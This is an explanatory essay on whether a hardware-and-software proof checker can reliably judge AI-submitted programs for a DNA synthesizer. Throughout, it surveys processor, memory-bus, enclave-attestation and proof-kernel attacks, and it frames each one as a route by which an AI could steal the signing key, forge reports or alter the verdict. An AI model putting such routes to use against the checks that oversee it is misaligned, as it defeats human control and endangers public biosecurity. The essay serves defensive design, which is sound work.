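A processor can leak a secret key even when it computes everything correctly. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start on them early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data those instructions loaded into the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor, stays there. An attacker can time later memory accesses to work out what the cache holds, and from that infer a secret that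 the discarded instructions handled.

Researchers published two attacks on this principle in January 2018. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on most Intel processors of the time. Operating systems fixed it by keeping most of their memory out of reach while ordinary programs run, which slowed some work. Spectre makes the processor guess wrong, so that a victim program speculatively handles its own secrets in a way that leaves traces. It has been much harder to eliminate because it exploits guessing itself, and a processor that never guessed would be far slower.

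Each set of repairs has left gaps. In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that Intel's hardware defence against one form of Spectre failed if the processor switched privilege levels before it had finished updating its record of past jumps. In September 2025, another ETH team published VMScape, an attack in which a customer's virtual machine reads secrets from the software that runs it on the host. On one generation of AMD processors, the attack leaked about 32 bytes per second, so an attacker who had located a 32-byte signing key could read it in about a second. Developers fixed the flaw by clearing the processor's record of past jumps, which usually slows the machine only slightly.

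These attacks could expose the key but not change the verdict. Most require the attacker's code to run on the same processor as the victim, and a proof checker can examine a program without running it, which removes most of the danger but perhaps not all of it. In 2018, researchers at Graz University of Technology demonstrated NetSpectre, which leaked data over a local network from a machine that ran none of the attacker's code. The attack leaked about 15 bits per hour, so a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours, and it worked only if the victim's software contained suitable sequences of instructions. A dedicated checker could keep its key on a separate signing chip, so that the processor that reads the AI's submissions never holds it.

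### Code beneath the operating system

Even a perfect operating system does not control everything on an ordinary processor. Intel and AMD chips have a System Management Mode, which runs code from the computer's manufacturer to handle jobs such as power control. The operating system can neither see this code nor stop it. In August 2024, two researchers at the security company IOActive revealed Sinkclose, a flaw that let an attacker who already controlled the operating system run code in this mode. It affected nearly all AMD processors going back to 2006. On some machines, malicious code planted this way could survive reinstalling the operating system, and one of the researchers said the owner would basically have to throw the computer away. AMD issued updates for many of its processors but not for some of the oldest.

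On a checker, such code could copy the key or change the result after the proof checker had finished. An inspector who examined every file on the disk would find nothing wrong.

Microcode is an even deeper layer of code, inside the processor itself, that determines how some instructions work. Manufacturers can update it to fix errors, and AMD's processors are designed to accept only updates signed by AMD. In early 2025, Google researchers revealed that the processors computed an update's fingerprint with an unsuitable function, whose key AMD had copied from an example in a public standard. The researchers could therefore make their own updates that the processors accepted as genuine. They demonstrated this by making the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4.

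That would be disastrous for a checker that relied on this instruction alone. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, each signature needs a fresh secret random number $k$. The signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, where $r$ depends only on $k$, and

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n.$$

Here $h$ is the fingerprint of the message, $d$ is the secret key and $n$ is a public constant. Someone who knows $k$ can solve the equation for $d$ from a single signature:

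$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n.$$

A designer can instead choose a scheme that derives $k$ from the message and the key. This removes the weakness, but the attacker can still change some other instruction. AMD replaced the faulty fingerprint function. An attacker needed control of the operating system to load false microcode, and the microcode disappeared when the machine lost power. Still, the processor checked its own updates with a small checker and a signature scheme, much like the device under discussion, and that check failed because of one badly chosen component.

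### Other processors with access to memory

A modern server contains many processors besides the main one. Network cards, GPUs and management chips can often read and write main memory directly, which saves the main processor from copying data for them. A proof about the main processor's program does not rule out the possibility that one of these other chips will overwrite that program.

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated the problem on an Nvidia computing platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers got in through either a data processing unit, a chip that helps run data centres, or a baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing a server remotely. From the data processing unit, they could read and change the machine's memory while an AI model was running. They altered the model's weights so that it told a user with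 chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. The same access would let an attacker change a proof checker's verdict or copy a key.

The demonstrated attack works only if the attacker has access to the right network and certain security settings are off. Nvidia said that the demonstration showed nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside specialists who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one called it fundamentally the same as other direct-memory attacks. The result is a reason to leave such chips out of a checker.

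The problem extends to much smaller devices. Researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested seven AI accelerators, chips that run machine-learning models inside phones, cameras and industrial equipment. The New Indian Express reported in 2026 that a malicious app could make six of the seven perform operations that the app itself was not permitted to perform. The researchers estimated that the flaw affected more than 128 chip designs and possibly over 100 million devices. A designer who picked a cheap off-the-shelf chip for a checker might well get an accelerator with it.

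The usual defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that switching it on helps against one of the April 2026 GPU attacks. But in the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues used their one silent triple flip to take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

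### An attacker below the digital model

Engineers describe a chip with a stack of models. The digital circuit is at the top, the physical layout is beneath it, and the physics of currents and materials is lower still. Each model is valid only if the one below behaves as expected. Chip makers' design rules usually ensure this, so a programmer can think about ones and zeros and ignore electric charge. In an online debate in 2024, Omohundro argued that Rowhammer shows an attacker can use permitted digital operations to disturb the physics and so make the digital model false. A proof that relies on that model then no longer applies to the chip.

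Plundervolt, Spectre and Eclypsium's attack also exploited something real that a model left out. For Plundervolt, it was voltage. In Spectre, the processor's digital circuits worked as designed, but the programmer's model left out the cache and the time each access takes. Eclypsium's attack, which also needed no physics, used a second processor that the model of the first left out.

Omohundro would prefer to design chips that provably implement their digital model. For the vulnerable memory already in use, he proposes formally modeling the electrical effect, describing every access pattern that could flip a bit, and using AI tools to rewrite programs so that they provably never produce such a pattern. He doubts that any other technique can deal with the problem.

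The second proposal would help a checker only if nobody else could run programs on it, since an attacker is unlikely to agree to have his code rewritten. It would also require an accurate electrical model of each type of memory, whose makers keep their defences secret. There are simpler options. Counters on every row address the cause directly, although someone still has to show that their threshold is low enough. A small checker might avoid DRAM altogether and use static memory, whose cells actively hold their values instead of relying on a charge that leaks. That would remove Rowhammer, but not voltage faults or errors in the processor.

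### The case for ordinary chips

There is a reasonable case for using ordinary processors anyway. Manufacturers have repaired or reduced most of these flaws. Millions of people use popular processors and thousands of researchers study them, so somebody may find a flaw that would go unnoticed in a rare chip. Rowhammer has been public since 2014, yet Sims wrote after the April 2026 attacks that nobody had reported its use outside research. An ordinary server is cheap and available now, while a special chip would take years to design and might contain new mistakes.

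Most of the attacks start with the attacker's code running on the victim's machine, which designers can forbid. They could take a plain computer, remove its GPU and network cards, disable its remote management, and run only the proof checker. Submissions would arrive over a simple data link and signed verdicts would leave over another. An AI could not then run Phoenix or VMScape on the machine, and to use Plundervolt or Sinkclose it would first have to find a bug that gave it control.

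Error-correcting memory also offers a chance of catching an attacker who is still preparing. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that searching for exploitable bit flips triggers errors that the system can detect. A checker could stop after a few corrected errors, which would be intolerable in a busy data centre but acceptable for a machine that does one job. However, Lin and colleagues found a way to locate double and triple flips without setting off the more serious alarm, though it took them about four days with full freedom to run code on the card.

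A dedicated machine still has to process whatever the AI sends. When a proof cites an earlier line, the proof checker looks that line up, so the AI has some influence over which parts of memory the machine reads and how often. Researchers have flipped bits through repeated reads using JavaScript on a web page, where the attacker also has no direct control over memory. Nobody appears to have done this with a proof, and the cache would normally keep repeated reads from reaching main memory. Designers could limit the risk by copying each submission into static memory and capping its length.

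Patches are less reassuring against a capable AI than against ordinary criminals, because they arrive only after someone has found the flaw and reported it. The Sinkclose flaw went undiscovered for about 18 years. Resistance to known attacks is also weak evidence of safety. *ρHammer* (2025) compared Rowhammer methods on two recent generations of Intel processors. Earlier methods flipped no bits, while its new method flipped about 1,000 bits a minute on one generation and about 2,300 on the other. An AI that discovered such a method would have no reason to publish it. Patching also requires keeping the update route open, which an AI could try to exploit.

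An ordinary machine, stripped down and kept offline, is therefore a sensible first checker, and it would probably stop an attacker who has only a data connection and no undiscovered flaw to exploit. But it does not justify the claim that an advanced AI cannot manipulate the verdict, because the trusted computing base would still include billions of transistors, along with microcode and management code that the owner cannot inspect. Anyone with physical access could also attach instruments to the machine or replace its memory, because an ordinary computer cannot detect that someone has opened the case and erase its key in time.

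## Whether secure enclaves in commercial chips close the gap

Processor makers already sell partial protection against a computer's owner or operating system that might be hostile. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that keeps one program's code and data out of reach of all other software, including the operating system. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves let different parties run the chip, secure it, and control the data. For the DNA synthesizer, the laboratory could run the server, Intel or AMD would secure the enclave, and a biosecurity authority would control the proof checker inside it.

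Tegmark and Omohundro named Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) as existing technology that provable contracts could build on, but did not claim that either was enough to guarantee security against a hostile AI. They said SGX provides "similar facilities" to Apple's product, but the two work quite differently, which affects what a checker could do with them.

### A separate core or a protected region

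Apple's Secure Enclave is a small second processor on the same chip as the main one. It generates random numbers, stores keys, and encrypts and decrypts data. The main processor can send it requests and get answers, but never handles the keys. AMD's server chips contain something comparable, the Platform Security Processor. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes it as an Arm core that has its own internal memory, starts before the main cores, and runs only firmware that AMD controls.

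SGX uses the main processor rather than a separate one. A program sets aside a region of memory, called an enclave, and the processor blocks other software from reading or changing it. The enclave's code shares cores and caches with other software, which is why speculative-execution attacks have been such a problem for SGX. Two newer products, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine in this way. Customers like this because their existing software runs unchanged, but it adds an entire operating system to the trusted computing base.

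A separate core exposes less to an attacker, but outsiders usually can't program it. Apple lets app developers create keys in the Secure Enclave and request signatures, but not load their own code there. A proof checker on Apple hardware would therefore have to run on the main processor and request a signature from the Secure Enclave for each program it accepts. An AI that took over the main processor could not copy the key, but it could request a signature for any program. With SGX, designers can put the proof checker and the key in the same protected region, so that the key signs only what the proof checker has accepted.

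### Attestation step by step

The synthesizer's firmware should accept a signing key only if there is evidence that the key belongs to the approved proof checker, and not to a program the AI wrote to imitate it. Attestation provides this evidence. Intel's version works roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, Intel places a random secret in each processor. The processor derives a signing key from the secret, and Intel issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Intel chip.
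2. When the server loads the proof checker into an enclave, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and its starting data. Engineers call this fingerprint the measurement.
3. The proof checker creates a key pair for signing verdicts. The processor then produces a report that contains the measurement, the version of the platform's security software and a little data from the program itself. Here that data would cover the new public key and a random number that the synthesizer has just sent. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
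4. A second enclave, which Intel wrote, confirms that the report came from the same processor and signs it with an attestation key. A third, also Intel's, uses the key from step 1 to certify the attestation key.
5. The synthesizer's firmware follows the signatures back from the report to the attestation key, from there to the chip's own key, and finally to Intel's root key, whose public half it already holds. It checks that Intel has not revoked any of the certificates and that the platform has the latest security updates. Then it compares the measurement with the one it expects.

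If everything matches, the firmware can start accepting verdicts signed with the new key. What it has learned is quite narrow:

$$\text{valid report} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a genuine chip loaded code with measurement } m$$

The attestation report doesn't show whether the code with measurement $m$ is correct. An enclave will attest to a buggy proof checker and protect it from interference even if the checker accepts an invalid proof from the AI. The measurement also describes the program only as it was when loaded. If the AI later takes control of the running program through a malformed submission, a fresh report will show the same measurement.

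A measurement is also just a long number until someone links it to source code that people have read. The usual way to do this is to publish the source and make compilation reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same program and therefore the same measurement.

The word "attestation" can cause confusion here. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for technical assurances about properties such as an AI model's fairness or robustness. A processor's report identifies the software but provides no such assurance, so people have to establish by other means that the software is any good.

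### What memory encryption leaves out

Most of an enclave's data does not stay on the processor. It travels over a set of wires, the memory bus, to memory modules elsewhere on the circuit board. The processor therefore encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. On current servers the encryption is deterministic, which means that the encrypted block $C$ depends only on the secret key $K$, the address $a$ and the data $D$:

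$$C = E_K(a, D)$$

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted block crosses the bus twice. An observer who has worked out how a few possible values look when encrypted can recognise them when they recur. This is harmless for data that rarely repeats, but some calculations process a secret key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. The observer can then recover the key piece by piece without breaking the encryption.

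Encryption also does not ensure that the processor gets back what it wrote. For that it needs two more protections. Integrity protection attaches a tag to each block, computed with a secret key, so that the processor can detect a changed block. Freshness protection adds a counter $n$ that goes up with every write, so that an old block no longer fits:

$$C = E_K(a, n, D), \qquad T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, n, C)$$

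Here $T$ is the tag, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function that nobody can compute without the key.

Suppose encryption alone protects the checker's stored verdict, a 32-bit word for accept or reject. If an attacker overwrites the encrypted block with random bits, the processor decrypts it to other random bits, which have only about a one in four billion chance of matching the accept word. Without freshness protection, however, the attacker can submit a safe program, copy the encrypted block that holds its acceptance, and put that block back at the same address while the checker is examining a dangerous program. The processor then decrypts the block to "accept". The length of the word does not prevent this, and neither does a tag without a counter, because the old tag is still valid for the old block.

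The first version of SGX, in ordinary PCs, had both protections. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave them up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The counters add the most overhead. There are too many to keep on the chip, so the processor stores them in outside memory and protects them with further layers of counters, until a single counter remains that fits on the chip. If each block of counters covers eight 64-byte blocks below it, 512 megabytes needs 8 layers and a terabyte needs 12, and one memory access may require checking several layers.

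This was a reasonable trade for server customers, who wanted a lot of memory and cared mainly about secrecy, but a checker needs nearly the reverse. Only its signing key has to be secret from the attacker. Everything else, including the program, the proof and the hazard list, two of which the AI wrote, has to be unaltered and current. A checker also needs far less than a terabyte of memory, so its designers could fully protect all of it, or keep the critical data on the chip and never send it over a bus.

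### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 contradict a vendor's claim, repeated in the RAND guide, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Until recently, one could argue that reading a server's memory bus was too difficult to worry about. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

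Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Birmingham and Durham in Britain developed the Battering RAM attack. It uses an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. This active device makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so software outside the enclave can access data inside it. Intel acknowledges that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. The attack also worked on AMD's SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reported that it followed BadRAM, an attack from late 2024 that broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment.

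The WireTap attack, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer, which only records what crosses the bus. It exploited deterministic encryption to recover the key an Intel server uses to sign its attestation reports. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at under $1,000, using second-hand electronics.

Both attacks on Intel chips were specific to third-generation Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory. Four weeks after Battering RAM, the WireTap group and its collaborators extended their method to DDR5 with TEE.fail. The attack again cost under $1,000 and needed no tools more specialised than tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues conclude that their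 results apply to nearly every server enclave then on the market.

TEE.fail recovered the chip's certified key from step 1 on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Anyone with this key can sign a report with any measurement, on any computer, for a program running outside an enclave. TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. The signing program was a version of OpenSSL's ECDSA code whose running time does not depend on the key. This stops an attacker from learning the key by timing the code, but not by observing the encrypted data. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software on the server, but it does not hide it from a device on the bus.

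The researchers also bypassed Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends enclave protection to graphics processors (GPUs), without extracting a key from a GPU. They forged an attestation for the main processor, then presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Users then had apparent proof that their work was protected when it was not. A GPU's attestation therefore offers little assurance unless something trustworthy ties it to the machine doing the work.

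Neither Intel nor AMD regards these attacks as flaws in its products. Intel says that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or anti-replay protection against someone with physical access, and that it stated this in 2021. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), on Battering RAM, and a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It planned no fix in either case because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

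There are a few partial repairs. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode cannot detect a passive interposer, which changes no data. Chuang and colleagues report that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing Intel processors, and they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A different physical attack might have let someone run code on AMD's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls that attack out of scope too, but lists fixes from December 2025.

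The makers' position is consistent, and they published the limits of their protection before the attacks. But many customers relied on protection the makers hadn't promised. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server in any location, as long as it presents a valid attestation. One of them, Secret, had a market value of $57 million and kept a copy of one master key in the enclave of every validator, the computers that run the network. Chuang and colleagues attacked one node and obtained the key to the whole network's confidential data.

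### Forged reports without physical access

A locked room would stop attacks that need physical access, but some attacks need only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the motherboard's startup firmware and the hypervisor, which is the software that runs a server's virtual machines. SEV-SNP is meant to protect against exactly this kind of attacker.

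AMD's chips keep a table in main memory that records which software may touch each page of memory. The security processor fills in the table when the server starts. Its writes travel through an internal network, which sends each request either to memory or to an attached device according to routing rules. The untrusted firmware sets some of these rules. Schlüter and colleagues found that the firmware could change the rules for devices, and that the network applied those rules first, contrary to AMD's documentation. The firmware could therefore divert the security processor's writes away from memory, so the table never received its proper contents.

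The hypervisor could then read and change the memory of a supposedly protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the exploit worked every time. If a checker ran in such a virtual machine, an AI that controlled the host could extract the signing key or change the verdict, and the synthesizer would still receive a report that appeared valid.

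AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check in the security processor's firmware on some Zen 5 products, and lists updates. It rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a risk to integrity, but Schlüter and colleagues report that they could read protected memory as well as write to it. Read access could expose a signing key kept there.

Other flaws have been found in the same area. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde changed the addresses of internal devices from the hypervisor, which made the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes an undocumented setting that a hypervisor could use to interfere with a protected program running on the same core. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed another set of unlocked registers that might let an administrator run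 code on the security processor. AMD has released or announced fixes for these last two flaws, and it found some of the flaws in the May bulletin itself.

The ETH team began by looking at both Intel and AMD, but gave up on Intel because its mechanism for checking the internal network is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD, which publishes much of its startup code. This doesn't show that Intel's enclaves are sturdier against this kind of attack. An AI with enough patience, or with stolen design documents, might keep working on Intel's mechanism.

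Fabricked also weakens the case for a separate security core. AMD's core was separate and ran only AMD's firmware, but it kept an essential table in shared memory and reached that memory over a network that others could configure. A separate core protects a checker only if it contains everything the checker's verdict depends on.

### In a guarded building and in hostile hands

The makers assumed that the chips would run in a guarded data centre. Someone has to open the server to fit an interposer, and anyone who looks inside afterwards can see it. Guards, cameras and inspections therefore work reasonably well against bus attacks, although interposers are now cheap enough that a bribed technician no longer needs a laboratory's help.

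Guarding the machine doesn't help, however, if the synthesizer accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge a report that his own signing key belongs to the approved proof checker. The synthesizer would then accept whatever he signs, without anyone having gone near the guarded machine. The remedy is to accept reports only from specific chips that someone has seen in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting lists of approved chips, or checks on a server's location. Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that others can tell who has physical control of a machine.

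If the chips come from an approved list and the machine is in a locked room, software attacks are the main remaining danger, and a machine that runs only the proof checker avoids most of them. Such a machine has little need for an enclave's main function, which is to isolate a program from other software on the same computer. The enclave would still provide attestation, which could let a regulator in another country confirm that the laboratory's machine had loaded the approved version of the proof checker. It would also make it harder for an administrator to take the key, although Fabricked shows that this protection has sometimes failed.

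A checker is much harder to protect in a hostile customer's laboratory, where the customer controls the firmware, the operating system and the memory bus. A list of approved chips doesn't help, since the customer has an approved chip. Blockchain networks face a similar problem, because their operators also own the servers and can profit from cheating. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, handled millions of dollars a month and used TDX to keep operators honest. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. No current server enclave is adequate here by itself. The device would also need a tamper-sensing cover around the processor and its memory, or a chip that never sends anything sensitive outside itself.

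Both settings also depend on the maker, because the validity of every report depends on a root key at Intel or AMD. An AI that obtained this key, or could get false certificates signed with it, could forge reports for chips that do not exist. A dedicated checker can avoid part of this dependence. Technicians can record its public key in the synthesizer's firmware when they install the checker, so the synthesizer can recognise it without a certificate from the maker. They would still have to trust the maker's processor and confirm in some other way which program was running when they recorded the key.

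## The program: a proof checker small enough to trust

The synthesizer can use attestation to learn which program a checker has loaded. People still need good reason to believe that this program never accepts an invalid proof, and it helps a great deal if the program is short and does very little.

A proof checker receives a list of axioms and rules, a statement, and the steps of a supposed proof of it. It accepts the proof if the steps lead from the axioms to exactly that statement, and rejects it otherwise.

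### A proof on a stack

Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990. It treats every mathematical statement as a string of symbols, and nearly every proof step substitutes some strings into others. A Metamath proof checker, or verifier, keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes entries only at the top.

*Metamath* (Megill and Wheeler, 2019) works through a five-step proof that `( s -> ( r -> p ) )`, or "s implies that r implies p", is a properly formed formula. Mathematicians wouldn't bother to prove this, but Metamath has no built-in grammar, so even this needs a proof. The proof can use four assumptions, `wp`, `wq`, `wr` and `ws`, which state that the letters p, q, r and s each stand for a formula ("wff", for well-formed formula). It can also use the rule `w2`, which states that if p and q are formulas, so is `( p -> q )`. The whole proof is the list of labels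 `ws wr wp w2 w2`.

| Step | Label | What the verifier does | Stack afterwards, top entry last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ws` | Adds the assumption about s | `wff s` |
| 2 | `wr` | Adds the assumption about r | `wff s`, `wff r` |
| 3 | `wp` | Adds the assumption about p | `wff s`, `wff r`, `wff p` |
| 4 | `w2` | Removes the top two entries, substitutes them into the rule and adds the result | `wff s`, `wff ( r -> p )` |
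| 5 | `w2` | Does the same again | `wff ( s -> ( r -> p ) )` |

One entry remains and it is identical to the claim, so the verifier accepts.

If the second label were `wq` instead of `wr`, every step would still obey a rule, but the verifier would end with `wff ( s -> ( q -> p ) )`. It would compare this with the claim, find a q where there should be an r, and reject the proof. If the second label were `w2`, the verifier would stop at that label, because the rule needs two entries and the stack would have only one.

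Rules of logic work the same way. The most familiar one, modus ponens, takes a proof of $A$ and a proof of $A \to B$ and yields $B$. Suppose an AI has proved that its program checks every order it receives, and that if the program checks every sequence it returns, the output is safe. A tired reader might treat "every order it receives" and "every sequence it returns" as the same thing and conclude that the output is safe. The verifier rejects this step because it accepts modus ponens only when $A$ is the same string of symbols in both proofs.

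Substitution needs one restriction. In arithmetic, for any number $y$ there is some $x$ that differs from $y$. If a proof could substitute $x$ for $y$, it would follow that some number differs from itself. Metamath rules can therefore require two variables to stay distinct, and the verifier checks this at every use. A verifier that skipped this check would still accept every correct proof, so its developers would also have to test it on incorrect ones to find the mistake.

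### Comparing the designs

Tegmark and Omohundro's favoured example, the 300-line Metamath verifier in Python, is one of several possible designs. Omohundro has since put its length at 350 lines. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) compares the speed of several verifiers on set.mm, Metamath's main library, which then held more than 23,000 proofs. Lean, a popular language for programs and proofs, has its own public comparison, the Kernel Arena, which lists the time and memory that rival checkers use. Its tests differ from those in *Metamath Zero*, so its figures are only a rough guide to how Lean compares with Metamath.

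| Design | Size and speed | What people must trust, besides the axioms and the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath | 300 to 350 lines in Python; faster verifiers check set.mm in 0.7 to 8 seconds | The verifier, the definitions, the grammar and the Python interpreter |
| Metamath Zero | Under 0.2 seconds for set.mm | The verifier, a readable specification file and the operating system |
| Lean | 63 seconds and 5 gigabytes of memory for one entry in the arena | A more complex kernel and the software that passes proofs to it |
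| Milawa and Candle | Machine code with a proof of correctness | The formal model of the processor and the prover that checked the correctness proof |

Metamath's simplicity leaves some work to its users. Definitions are simply extra axioms, and most verifiers do not check that they are harmless. Carneiro counted 17 verifiers, of which one could do this. The grammar can also be dangerous. Let ⊥ stand for a false statement, and suppose someone defines implication without parentheses. The string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ then has two readings:

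$$\bot \to (\bot \to \bot) \qquad\qquad (\bot \to \bot) \to \bot$$

The reading on the left is true, because a false statement implies anything. The reading on the right is false, because ⊥ → ⊥ is true and ⊥ is not. A program that processes only strings treats the two readings as the same. An AI could prove the string under the true reading, then use it under the false one, combining it with ⊥ → ⊥ to obtain ⊥. The grammar of set.mm is free of such ambiguities, but a new specification might not be.

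Metamath Zero prevents this by storing each formula as a tree, which records how its parts fit together. It also has proper definitions, which the verifier checks. Carneiro divides the input into a specification file, which people read and trust, and a proof file, which nobody needs to read. For the synthesizer, biosecurity experts would write the specification file and store it in the checker, and the AI would supply only the proof.

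Carneiro also runs the verifier as a separate program. Many provers keep a small trusted kernel inside a much larger application, and he warned that an error elsewhere in the application could corrupt the kernel, even if the kernel's own code was perfect. He also argued that a shorter run leaves less time for hardware faults and other interference, so a fast checker gives an attacker less time to disturb its voltage.

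Lean is much more widely used. A talk from Lean (2026) reported more than 250,000 installations and 9,000 code repositories that depend on it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in mathematics, explains that Lean's kernel checks a complete tree of deductions, whatever tool produced it. The kernel should therefore reject a faulty proof that results from a mistake in a proof-finding tool. The reference kernel is written in C++, and other programmers have written independent ones, including nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. But the kernel has to implement elaborate rules for user-defined data types, which Metamath's verifiers do not.

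A short program can still have a bug, so some researchers have proved their checkers correct. Jared Davis built Milawa from a simple core checker and a series of more powerful ones, each proved to accept only what the core could prove. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved the system sound down to its machine code. Candle, a version of an older prover named HOL Light, has a similar proof. Another prover, HOL4, checked both soundness proofs, so people still have to trust HOL4. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) restates the theorem that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a soundness proof has to assume something beyond the checker's own logic.

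For this device, something like Metamath Zero with a Milawa-style correctness proof looks like the best choice. In 2019 Carneiro was still working on a proof that his verifier is correct down to the binary program, and he has since built a compiler meant for that purpose. The main drawback of a very simple language is that people find writing proofs in it laborious, but here an AI writes them. It could find a proof in Lean and translate it into the simpler language. As long as people had written the specification directly in that language, a faulty translation of the proof would only cause a rejection.

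### Turning "this program is safe" into a theorem

A proof checker works only with statements of logic, so something has to convert the program and the safety rule into such a statement. In Necula's original version of proof-carrying code, a separate component called the verification condition generator does this. It goes through the machine code one instruction at a time and writes down what must be true for each risky operation to obey the rule. If all these conditions hold, the program is safe. Necula and Peter Lee first tried the method on packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system to sort network traffic. An accepted filter could run at full speed because the system did not need to test each memory access while the filter ran.

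Consider a loop that reads a table of $n$ entries, numbered from 0 to $n-1$. It starts with $i = 0$, and as long as $i < n$, it reads entry $i$ and adds 1 to $i$. The safety rule is that every read must stay inside the table, so $0 \le i < n$. The generator cannot know how often the loop will run. The program's author therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here $0 \le i$ is enough, and the generator produces three conditions:

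$$
\begin{aligned}
&0 \le 0 && \text{(the invariant holds at the start)}\\
&0 \le i \;\wedge\; i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < n && \text{(the read is inside the table)}\\
&0 \le i \;\wedge\; i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i+1 && \text{(the invariant still holds after one pass)}
\end{aligned}
$$

All three are easy to prove. If the programmer had written $i \le n$ in the loop test, the condition for the read would become

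$$0 \le i \;\wedge\; i \le n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < n,$$

which is false when $i = n$, so no sound checker could accept a proof of it. Nobody has to trust the invariant either. If an AI supplies a false one, some condition will be impossible to prove.

The generator, however, has to be correct. Suppose it treats a computer's numbers as ordinary whole numbers, and an AI submits a program that reads entry $i$ whenever $i + 1 < n$. This is safe for whole numbers, so the AI can supply a valid proof, but the proof doesn't describe what the processor does. A 32-bit signed number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and on most processors adding 1 to that value gives −2,147,483,648. This is less than $n$, so the test passes and the program reads memory far outside the table.

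Andrew Appel and others later proposed foundational proof-carrying code, which removes the generator from the trusted computing base. Its proofs derive the program's safety directly from a formal definition of what each machine instruction does. These proofs are longer, which is acceptable if an AI writes them. The definition of the instructions still has to match the processor.

At the synthesizer, the hazard-list rule requires a bounds proof, because a program that can write outside its own data might overwrite the list or change a sequence after comparing it. But the bounds proof doesn't rule out hazardous DNA sequences, so the AI must also prove that $P(x)$ never matches an entry in $H$.

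### How proof checkers have failed

A soundness bug is a bug that lets a kernel accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* describes the usual demonstration, which is a proof of the statement False that the kernel certifies. Anything follows from False, so one such proof can be used to prove any statement.

In 2026 people working with AI systems found several soundness bugs in Lean. In July, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, the kind of danger Carneiro had warned about. Anyone who could do that already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

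Three days later, Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on Candle, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have long suspected that this is true, but nobody has proved it. Kumar's proof exploited the kernel's handling of nested data types. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the developers' account that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and that they released a fix an hour after his report.

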